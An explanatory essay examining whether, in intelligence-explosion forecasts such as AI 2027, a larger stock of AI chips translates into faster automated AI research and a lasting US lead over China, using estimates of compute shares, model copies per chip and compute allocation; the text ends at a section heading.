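# How intelligence explosion scenarios turn a compute lead into a research-speed lead

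## The claim that a compute lead becomes a research lead

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each improvement helps produce the next. I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that human intelligence would then fall far behind.

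Present-day versions of the intelligence explosion idea add a competitor. Building a powerful AI model takes the computing power (compute) of many thousands of specialised chips, and some companies and countries have far more of it than others. According to several forecasts, this difference will matter more once AI systems do AI research. A "project" is one company, or one merged national effort, that pools its chips. In these forecasts, the project with more chips (the leader) can run more artificial researchers and test more of their ideas, so it improves its AI faster and pulls away from a rival (the laggard) that started only slightly behind.

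*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. OpenBrain reaches superhuman AI by the end of 2027, ahead of DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year when they published the scenario, but in November 2025 they added that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

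### Two statements of the claim

Many readers of the scenario thought it underrated China. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, replied in a blog post, *Why America Wins*, which praises Chinese talent, infrastructure and companies but concludes that "it all comes down to compute". The post estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. Because many companies share those chips, it compared the largest single projects rather than inferring from the national totals that American AI would progress five times as fast. It expected a merged Chinese effort to hold about 10 per cent of world compute and the leading American company 15 to 20 per cent, or one and a half to two times as much. In the scenario, China lags by three to six months through 2028.

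The group doubted that China could make up the shortfall with better methods, partly because methods leak. Companies read each other's papers, hire each other's staff, study each other's models and sometimes steal, so neither country can easily keep a large lead in methods. The other main reason was that better methods come from experiments, and experiments need chips. The group described an extreme case in which AI enlarges the pool of research talent a thousandfold, with every new member as good as the best human researcher, and progress is still only 25 times faster. By comparison, a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would make little difference.

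Anthropic's *2028* (2026) states the claim more strongly. The essay, published in May 2026 by the developer of the Claude models, describes two possible states of the US–China competition in 2028. Anthropic argues that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a laboratory with more compute runs more experiments and finds more improvements. This effect grows as AI models take over parts of the research. In this way "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a lasting lead in AI itself. Anthropic puts the present American lead at several months or more. It thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

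Anthropic has a stake in this claim because it competes with the Chinese laboratories it writes about. It asks for tighter export controls, action against distillation and government help in promoting American AI abroad, all of which would benefit its business. It also gives no calculation to get from a ratio of chips to its figure of 12 to 24 months. The AI Futures Project wants stricter chip controls too, but would prefer that both countries stop racing and agree on an international framework.

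The two arguments reach a similar conclusion for reasons that partly conflict. The AI Futures Project argues that leaks keep the two countries' methods roughly level, so the lead depends on which has more chips. Anthropic argues that having more chips leads to better methods, and that this advantage lasts. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on keeping those methods secret, because an algorithmic advantage that a rival copies within weeks has little time to compound. Anthropic partly concedes this when it attributes the narrowness of today's gap to distillation and loopholes in the export controls. The AI Futures Project's argument holds even if methods leak, but it implies a smaller lead.

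### The terms of the argument

A project uses compute in three ways. Training compute builds a model, experiment compute tests ideas for building better ones, and inference compute runs the finished model. The three uses compete for the same chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends 6 per cent of its compute on running copies of its research AI and 25 per cent on experiments in June 2027.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets developers get the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to it and the other half to increased compute.

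Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A project with half as many chips as its rival but twice the algorithmic efficiency has the same effective compute. This is why the claim depends so much on how easily algorithms leak.

An automated researcher is an AI system that does the work of a human AI researcher and that a project can run in many copies. Similarly, a firm whose software did all of an accountant's work could start another copy and pay for the computer time instead of finding and hiring a second good accountant. The hard part is building an AI that does all of the work. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, distinguishes an AI that only writes and runs experiments as well as the best engineers from one that also decides which experiments should get the compute and what their results mean, a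 skill researchers call research taste.

The progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how many weeks of work without AI newer than 2024 would equal one week of work with it, so if the answer is five weeks, the multiplier is 5. The measure covers the whole research process, including the time that experiments take to run, so it is far lower than the speed-up of any single task such as coding. It also compares progress with and without the newer AI, and research gets harder in both cases as people use up the easy discoveries, so a high multiplier does not guarantee that progress looks fast. The multiplier applies only to algorithms. In *AI 2027*, a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole about five times faster, because the supply of chips keeps growing at its usual rate.

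### Level, pace and gap

Arguments about AI races tend to conflate having the better AI today, improving faster, and being on the way to a bigger lead. A savings account shows the difference. Anna puts 1,000 euros into an account that pays 10 per cent a year, and Ben puts the same sum into the same kind of account one year later. Ten years after Anna's deposit, she has about 2,594 euros and he has about 2,358. She has more money, and her balance grows faster because she earns 10 per cent on a larger sum. The gap between them widens from 236 euros after ten years to 612 after twenty. Yet Ben reaches every balance exactly one year after Anna did, so her lead measured in time stays at one year.

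Anna's lead in time grows only if she gets the better interest rate. If Ben's account pays 8 per cent, he reaches her ten-year balance about 3.4 years after she did, and her twenty-year balance about 5.8 years after. For the claim about AI to hold, extra compute has to act like the better rate, making the leader faster than the laggard will be when the laggard reaches the same capability. Showing that the leader's research runs faster on a given date is not enough, because a rival a few months behind on the same accelerating path would also be slower on that date.

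In the August 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and moving at half its pace, mainly because it has less compute. DeepCent's AIs multiply its research speed by 10, while OpenBrain's multiply theirs by 25. New American chip restrictions make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink. But part of the difference between the multipliers exists because DeepCent, being two months behind, is using older AIs. Only the rest of the difference can lengthen the lead in months.

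### From chips to months, step by step

The claim is a chain of calculations in which each step takes the previous result as its input.

1. Count the compute that each project can spend on research. How many chips does the leader have, relative to the laggard, after customers and products have taken their share? The main objection is that national totals exaggerate the ratio. The AI Futures Project's own fivefold American advantage shrinks to twofold at most when it compares single projects.

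2. Turn the chips into automated researchers. How many copies can a project run, how fast do they work, and how much of a researcher's job can each one do? Here sceptics answer that the job itself changes. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop of July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. One view there was that, as AI takes over some tasks, human researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work which AI cannot yet do. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots.

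3. Turn researchers and experiments into research speed. How much faster does research go if a project doubles its automated researchers, its experiment compute, or both? Most of the dispute is about bottlenecks. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slow parts come to dominate. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better choice of experiments can raise the value of the slow parts even when nobody can make them quicker. A shortage of experiment compute has a double effect on the claim, since it limits what a crowd of automated researchers can add and also makes the leader's extra chips worth more.

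4. Convert the difference in speed into months of lead. How long after the leader does the laggard reach the same capability? The objection is diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an illustration themselves: if ordinary research would hit its limits after five to ten years, research with a multiplier of 100 hits them after 18 to 37 days. A leader that has reached such a ceiling stays there while the laggard closes in, unless it finds a new method or adds more chips.

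5. Subtract what the laggard copies. How many of the leader's advances reach the laggard through publication, hiring, theft, released models or distillation, and how soon? If most of them arrive quickly, the leader's extra research speed also pays for its rival's progress. Defenders of the claim reply that copying still takes compute and that security will improve as the stakes rise.

Some forecasts include a feedback loop in which better AI earns the money or designs the chips that give the leader more compute.

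New evidence may not settle the disputes about automation soon. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected an explosion and people who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against their view. For instance, models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected a plateau saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected an explosion blamed the software around the model, which they thought better tools would soon fix.

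## Counting the compute one project can spend on research

The calculation starts with the leader's and the laggard's research compute. Each figure should be the compute of the largest project on that side, minus whatever that project uses for other purposes. Estimates for whole countries are easier to find, but research happens inside individual projects. OpenAI cannot test an idea on chips that Google uses to rank advertisements, and two laboratories that keep their results secret may both run the same failed experiment.

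*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a 2025 commentary from the American research organisation RAND, compares chips to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer units and has less room to try new products. RAND estimated that the United States had 77 per cent of world AI compute and China had 12 per cent, but still expected Chinese models to match American ones that year. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that China only needs to gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. CSIS thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time.

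Both arguments are about training one competitive model, which takes a certain number of chips. In research, every extra chip allows more experiments, so RAND's factory with few production lines falls behind there. A Chinese effort that pooled only enough chips for one big training run could train a model as good as an American one and still do research more slowly.

### How a fivefold gap becomes a twofold one

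The fivefold gap compares two countries' shares of the world's advanced chips, 75 and 15 per cent. Individual companies had much smaller shares than their countries. The AI Futures Project estimated about 15 per cent for Google, 5 to 10 per cent for OpenAI, and barely 1 per cent for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. OpenAI's share was therefore at least five times DeepSeek's, so comparing companies instead of countries does not by itself shrink the gap.

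The gap shrinks because the scenario has China merge its compute, starting in 2026, while American companies stay separate. The arithmetic is:

ratio between projects = national ratio × (leader's share of its country's compute ÷ laggard's share of its country's compute)

The American leader has 15 to 20 per cent of world compute, which is 20 to 27 per cent of American compute. The Chinese effort has 10 per cent of world compute, which is 67 per cent of Chinese compute. The American leader therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese effort, although the United States has five times as much as China. If each country merged two-thirds of its chips into one project, the American project would have five times as much compute as the Chinese one.

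The ratio would be higher still if neither country merged its AI projects. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the compute supplement to *AI 2027*, expects China's four largest technology companies to own a combined 8 per cent of world compute at the end of 2027. If they held equal shares, each would have 2 per cent, and the American leader would have 7.5 to 10 times as much as any of them. Dean also estimates that a merged Chinese effort would have 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the later post, which lowers the ratio of the American leader's compute to that of the merged effort to between 1.25 and 1.7.

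The AI Futures Project calls the one-sided merger a conservative assumption, meaning one that favours China. That seems fair, because the merger would force competing companies to hand over their most valuable equipment. The nearest existing scheme that CSIS describes is a state network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power across China. Its 2025 target was equivalent to about 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the conversion rate CSIS uses, a small fraction of what the scenario requires. Sharing computing power through a network is also different from putting all the chips under one research team.

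The starting estimate also matters. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025. These figures don't account for chip performance, so they understate the American advantage. At the high end, Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if Washington tightens its restrictions. The table applies the scenario's pattern of merging to each national figure.

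| Source of the national figure | National ratio | Ratio between largest projects |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, counting chips | 3.1 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 | 1.5 to 2 |
| RAND | 6.4 | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| Anthropic, with tighter controls | 11 | 3.3 to 4.4 |

The last row probably understates the compute a Chinese project would have, because a China with far fewer chips would have a stronger reason to merge more than two-thirds of them.

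### What the laboratories had at the end of 2025

Forecasters usually count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Dean expected the world's stock of compute to grow from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, has since estimated how much compute the largest American laboratories use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

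| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gave 1.64 million, so the OpenAI estimate is fairly solid. The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small, so Epoch AI widened the range.

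Google DeepMind's compute is the hardest to count. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were running. Half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 per cent of that half, through products that run its Gemini models, and 57 per cent of the other half. This comes to 46 per cent of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e. The range for DeepMind is wide because both shares are informed guesses.

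On the median figures, OpenAI had 1.1 times DeepMind's compute, so Google, which owns the most AI chips in the world, may have had a smaller AI project than OpenAI, which owns almost none. The ranges overlap so much that nobody outside the companies can say which was ahead. A lead of 1.1 times is also smaller than the one the scenario gives an American company over a merged China, so if chips decide the race, the leader's closest rival may well be American.

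Each laboratory's share of world compute depends on whether the total includes chips that have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI then had 10 to 15 per cent of the running total, and the five laboratories together probably had less than half. Dean's forecast gave the leading company about 9 per cent for the second half of 2025, so compute was concentrating at least as fast as in the scenario. *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that Epoch AI does not yet cover Chinese laboratories, so the figure for a merged Chinese project is still a projection.

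### What is left after customers

OpenAI serves around a billion users. Epoch AI finds that the company used about half its compute in 2025 to serve them and the other half for research and development, including training. That second half was about 900,000 H100 equivalents.

Anthropic has moved its compute spending further towards research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) analyses the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to go public. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27 per cent went on serving paying customers, down from 44 per cent a year earlier, and at least 66 per cent went on training, research and internal use of its Claude models.

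The share of compute a laboratory puts into research can affect its ranking as much as its total compute does. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had almost 1.5 times Anthropic's compute. If Anthropic was already putting 66 per cent into research and development by then, it had just under 800,000 H100e for that work, and OpenAI's advantage in research compute was less than 1.2 times. If Anthropic's share was still about half, as in early 2025, OpenAI's advantage was still about 1.5 times. These are shares of spending, which may not match shares of chips exactly.

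The same adjustment applies to the comparison with China. If the American leader puts half its compute into research while a merged Chinese effort, with fewer customers to serve, puts in three-quarters, then having 1.5 to 2 times as much total compute gives the leader only 1 to 1.3 times as much research compute. If the shares are reversed, it has 2.25 to 3 times as much. Dean breaks down the uses of compute only for the leading company, so the scenario's figures do not show which case is more likely. Turning customers away to free compute for research would also leave the leader with less money for its next data centre.

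Dean expects the leading company to shift compute from customers to research. In his forecast, serving customers falls from 33 per cent of its compute in 2024 to 13 per cent at the end of 2027, because the company keeps its best models for its own use. Over the same period, experiments rise from 4 to 35 per cent and running automated researchers from 1 to 6 per cent. Training and generating training data take most of the rest. The company's total compute grows 60-fold, from 250,000 to 15 million H100e, and its compute for experiments and automated researchers grows almost 500-fold, from about 12,500 to about 6 million.

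Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and its starting point of 4 per cent of compute for experiments may be too low. More than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that most of that share went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments would then have taken more than a quarter of the total. Some of the difference is probably because Dean counts attempts at the next big model as training. But if laboratories already use a quarter of their compute for experiments, they can gain much less than ninefold by moving more chips to experiments when automation arrives.

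### Other ways to count the same chips

The ratios so far compare the chips each side has at one moment, so they leave out growth. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If a Chinese project keeps pace with the world, a leader that starts with twice its compute and grows at OpenAI's rate has 2.7 times as much after one year and 3.6 times as much after two.

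The gap in yearly production looks larger still. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, a ratio of 25 to one. That figure leaves out the foreign chips that China already has or still manages to buy. Production does change the total stock quickly, though. If America starts with five times China's compute and triples its stock in a year, while China adds one unit for every 25 that America adds, the ratio rises from 5 to almost 11. Using 25 as the compute lead therefore exaggerates it, though assuming that the lead will stay at 5 may understate it.

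How fast a model writes depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, rather than on processing performance. The model produces one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model out of its memory again. Dean therefore switches to a unit based on bandwidth for the chips that run automated researchers. He expects the leader to have specialised chips by 2027, each equivalent to 100 H100s in processing and 200 in bandwidth, so the million H100e it sets aside for automated researchers at the end of that year count as two million.

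If the laggard had only ordinary chips, a compute ratio of 1.5 to 2 would double to between 3 and 4 for running automated researchers and stay the same for experiments that resemble small training runs. But China's chips may also be better suited to running models than to training them. CSIS includes 1.9 million of Nvidia's H20 and B20 chips in its count for China, and RAND describes the H20 as better suited to running models than training them. Comparing processing power alone would understate the capacity of those chips to run automated researchers.

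Neither measure accounts for how well a project can use its chips together. RAND estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's best. The larger number of chips would use more energy and make it harder to spread one job across all of them. RAND also judged Nvidia's software and networking to be well ahead of Chinese alternatives. A merged Chinese fleet would mix several kinds of chip, so it would probably support less research per H100e than a fleet from one maker.

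Most laboratories rent their chips, which complicates any count based on ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. A data centre's location is no better guide to who uses it, because companies can use machines in other countries over the internet, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Dean estimates that China's four big technology companies owned 9 per cent of world compute at the end of 2024, but that China used 14 per cent, because he assumes it also had access to many chips in Malaysia and Singapore. The American leader would have 2.5 to 3.3 times as much compute as a Chinese project that merged two-thirds of what those companies own, but 1.6 to 2.1 times as much as one that merged two-thirds of what China uses.

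For research, the compute a project can use is a better measure than the compute it owns, as long as the project can keep using it. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. That was roughly half of the compute SpaceXAI had been using a few months earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, either company can end SpaceXAI's contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice once their initial periods run out in early 2027. Because the two companies are rivals, SpaceXAI might well want its chips back just as automated research makes them more valuable. Anthropic now plans its own data centres (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), a step Dean had expected the leading company to take at about this time.

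The compute ratio that matters is the one when AI takes over research, and nobody knows when that will be. The AI Futures Project's figures are for 2027 and 2028. It says China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came only in the 2030s, when China might be making large numbers of chips itself. Growing concentration of compute in American companies would instead favour the United States. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of world compute between them, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's total triples. They would hold 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI doubts that this can go on for long. Once a few laboratories use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows, and spending on AI data centres is already approaching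 a trillion dollars a year.

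## Turning chips into automated researchers

The number of automated researchers a chip can run depends on its memory, which limits how many copies of a model fit on it, and its bandwidth, which limits how fast those copies write. Dean works through both limits for the leading company in 2027.

### Fitting copies onto a chip

The calculation starts with the model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Dean expects the largest training runs of early 2027 to use about 1,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4. He takes an estimate that the company's later GPT-4o uses 200 billion parameters at a time and multiplies that number by the square root of 1,000 to get 6.3 trillion, which he rounds up generously to 10 trillion. If each parameter takes half a byte, the model fills 5 terabytes (TB) of memory.

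An H100 holds about 90 gigabytes (GB), so a project would need 56 of them to store the model once. Dean expects the leader to have a specialised chip by then with 60 times the silicon area of an H100. It would hold 17.8 TB, read 720 TB a second and cost about $600,000, mostly for memory. Memory is already the main expense in real chips, at nearly two-thirds of component costs in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

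Copies on the same chip share one set of parameters, so a second copy does not need another 5 TB. Each copy does need its own working memory (engineers call it the key-value cache) for the text it has read and written so far. Models handle text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and for every token each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers. Dean assumes 20,000 tokens per copy, 250 layers and 50,000 numbers in a list. A common technique, grouped-query attention, cuts the storage to about a tenth:

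20,000 tokens × 250 layers × 2 lists × 50,000 numbers × 0.1 × 0.5 bytes = 25 GB per copy

After storing the parameters, the chip has 12.8 TB left. Dean sets aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, and the remaining 11 TB holds the working memory of 440 copies. A thousand chips therefore run 440,000 copies.

To write one more token for each of its 440 copies, a chip has to read the parameters once and each copy's working memory, a total of 16 TB. At 720 TB a second, it can do this 45 times a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second, roughly four times Dean's estimate of human thinking speed.

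The number of copies per chip depends heavily on the 20,000-token length, which Dean chose because it was typical of requests to OpenAI's models at the time. An automated researcher that keeps a large body of code and a week of results in context might need 200,000 tokens, and then only 44 copies would fit on each chip, at the same speed.

### Trading copies for speed

To run faster copies, a project has to give each one more bandwidth. In Dean's opposite extreme, ten chips share one model and only ten copies use it. The chips together read 7,200 TB a second, and writing one token for every copy takes 5.3 TB of reading, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. At this ratio, a thousand chips run 1,000 copies.

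Both extremes come from the same formula, with the copies and chips counted for each group that shares one set of parameters:

tokens per second for each copy = (720 × chips) ÷ (5 + 0.025 × copies)

The fast copies write 30 times as quickly as the crowded ones, but there are 440 times fewer of them. Total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, because the chips spend nearly all their bandwidth rereading parameters to serve only ten copies at a time.

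Some existing chips have far more bandwidth. Cerebras, an American chip maker, sells one that reads 21,000 TB a second but holds only 44 GB. Storing one copy of the 10-trillion-parameter model would take more than 110 of them, at $2 million to $3 million each.

The sensible arrangements lie between the extremes. Dean assumes that the leader cares about equally for numbers and speed, which he calls a naive speculation, and arrives at these figures for 2027:

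| Quarter of 2027 | Compute for running copies (H100e) | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion |
| Second | 600,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion |
| Third | 800,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion |
| Fourth | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion |

The formula reproduces the first row. The leader has 4,000 of the specialised chips in that quarter. If it groups them in fours and runs 300 copies on each group, it has 300,000 copies, each writing 230 tokens a second. Each copy is five times as fast as at the crowded extreme, while total output per chip is only 13 per cent lower.

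This approach depends on the four chips exchanging data fast enough to work like one. Dean did not fully model the delays between chips but thinks they are unlikely to change the figures much. The delays might matter more for a Chinese project, whose networking equipment RAND judged to be well behind Nvidia's.

Estimates of the number of copies differ by up to a factor of five. Dean's summary gives a higher estimate than his table, with a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the leader 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second, using 5 per cent of 10 million H100 equivalents. They treat these copies as equivalent to 50,000 researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans.

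These uncertainties matter less for the comparison between leader and laggard, because if the model were twice as large, both projects would run fewer copies and the ratio between them would hardly change. The ratio changes when the two projects run different models. Suppose the laggard has half the leader's chips and is three months behind. In the fourth quarter it would still be running the 5-trillion-parameter model. Using the output per chip in the table, the leader's copies would write about 2.3 times as much in total as the laggard's. If the laggard were nine months behind, they would write three times as much.

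The copies also improve over the year. Their number only doubles in 2027, while Dean's progress multiplier rises from 4 to 2,000. Almost all of the forecast explosion therefore comes from better researchers, and only a small part comes directly from the extra chips.

### Why many copies cannot replace fast ones

Suppose a project has to check 440,000 separate pieces of code, and each check takes 20,000 tokens of reading and thought. The 440,000 slow copies do one check each and finish in about seven and a half minutes. The thousand fast copies do 440 checks each, one after another, and take almost two hours.

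If both groups are given a single problem that takes a million tokens of reasoning, in which every step depends on the one before, a fast copy finishes in 12 minutes and a slow copy needs more than six hours. The other 439,999 slow copies can't speed this up, because none of them can start step 500 before step 499 is done. They can all attempt the problem independently, and the best attempt will probably be better than an average one, but it will still take more than six hours.

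Research tasks such as debugging, searching the literature and testing variations of a known method divide up well among many researchers, but working out why an experiment failed and deciding what to try next often do not. A large group also wastes effort in ways that a small, fast one avoids. Two copies of the same model that see the same results will tend to have the same idea, and a copy can use another's discovery only after taking the time to read about it. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that having mostly identical researchers multiplies research speed by 0.28 to 0.95.

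They estimate that making every researcher 30 times faster speeds up research sevenfold, while then increasing the number of researchers 30-fold only triples it again. Dean expects projects to shift towards speed in 2028, as extra copies add less and new chips arrive. The next section gives a formula for the penalty for parallel work.

The laggard has to make the same choice with fewer chips. With half the leader's chips in early 2027, it could run 150,000 copies at the leader's full speed of 230 tokens a second, or match the leader's 300,000 copies at about 144 tokens a second each. If the penalty for parallel work is as steep as Kokotajlo and Lifland think, the laggard should keep the speed, because having half as many copies would reduce its research by much less than half.

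### Why experiments get more chips than researchers

Dean divides the leader's compute as follows in 2027, in per cent:

| Use | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 30 | 27 | 22 | 20 |
| Generating training data | 27 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Experiments | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
| Running automated researchers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
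| Monitoring AI systems | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Dean limits the researchers to 6 per cent of the leader's compute because a larger share would leave the leader with plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments. In the fourth quarter, the leader could double its workforce to 1.2 million copies by moving another 6 per cent of its compute from experiments to researchers. This would cut its experiment compute by about a sixth, so Dean's allocation makes sense only if that cut would slow research more than the extra copies would speed it up.

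Compute for experiments is already scarce in this forecast. Dean estimates that OpenAI used an average of 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024, or about ten per employee on his assumption that it had about 1,000 employees. The leader has about 3.3 H100e of experiment compute per copy in early 2027 and almost 9 at the end of the year, but each copy thinks 20 to 40 times as fast as a person. For the same amount of thinking, a copy therefore has 40 to 60 times less experiment compute than an employee had in 2024. The drop would be larger if OpenAI used more than 10,000 chips for experiments that year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest.

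Once research is automated, a laggard can match the leader's number of researchers more easily than its experiments. Suppose the laggard has 7.5 million H100e at the end of 2027, the leader has 15 million, and both have the same model and the same kinds of chip. The laggard can match the leader's 600,000 copies by spending 12 per cent of its compute on them instead of 6. To match the leader's experiments, it would have to spend 70 per cent of its compute, which would leave little for training, data and customers.

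A project can therefore make up a shortage of copies fairly easily by moving chips between uses, but it cannot make up a shortage of experiments this way. If the 6 and 35 per cent are about right, a twofold compute lead matters mainly as a twofold lead in experiments. If researchers are the scarcer input, the leader would devote more compute to running them, and the laggard would struggle more to match its number of copies. The obvious way to check Dean's allocation is against the laboratories' own figures.

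### What the laboratories report

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to carry out tasks. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That is about a tenth of the 300,000 copies in the forecast for early 2027.

The forecast doesn't give a number of copies for 2026, but its other figures imply one. Dean expected the leading company to use 4 per cent of about 4 million H100e on automated researchers that year, or 160,000 H100e. Each copy in his forecast for early 2027 uses the bandwidth of about 2.7 H100s, so 160,000 H100s would run about 60,000 copies. Anthropic ran half that number on one platform, and it had started the year with about 1.2 million H100e. On this rough comparison, automated research was at least keeping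 up with the forecast.

The comparison assumes that an Anthropic agent uses as much compute as one of Dean's copies, which write without stopping. An agent may wait an hour for a program to finish, using almost no compute while it waits. Anthropic's agents may also run on smaller models. The one compute figure the company released is that about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Without the total, this figure can't be used to work out what share of the company's chips the agents used.

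OpenAI measures agents in hours of work, and its result looks quite different. In mid-August its researchers used the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour agent shifts for every day a human researcher worked, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. That is about one agent per researcher, working day and night, so 2,000 researchers would keep about 2,000 agents busy on average. Anthropic may run many more agents than OpenAI, but the two companies probably also count differently. Either way, OpenAI was far from the workforce that Kokotajlo and Lifland require for their first milestone, the superhuman coder: 30 agents for every human researcher, each coding 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer.

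Spending comes closer to measuring compute. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives $1,500 for September, and OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) gives $2,400 for October, when the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. The median rose fourfold in two months, much faster than any growth in chips, so agents were probably taking a larger share of OpenAI's compute. But customer prices include a profit margin and vary between models, so some of the rise may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

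Neither measure shows how much of a researcher's job the agents can do. By October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for running finished models. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August under human supervision, and Mint reports that it did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The 30,000 agents were therefore doing parts of many researchers' jobs, while the copies in Dean's scenario do a top programmer's whole job by early 2027.

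OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute. This can be consistent with a forecast that spends only 6 per cent on automated researchers, because the question was about losing all the agents. A team might give up a lot to avoid that and still have little use for twice as many. The answer suggests that in 2026 research labour was still scarce enough for teams to trade a large part of their experiments for it.

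There are signs that the balance is moving towards Dean's picture. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, and the company warned that available compute may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that reports these figures, cautions that the overall pace of progress will probably rise more slowly than such measures of activity.

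The most direct test would be to see how each laboratory divides its compute between agents, experiments and everything else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track this division and that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. It also suggests tracking how much of the research budget goes to compute rather than to staff. If the leading laboratories turned out to use 20 per cent of their compute for agents in 2027, Dean's forecast would underestimate the number of copies, and copies would account for more of the advantage from a compute lead.

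## How research speed depends on researchers and experiments

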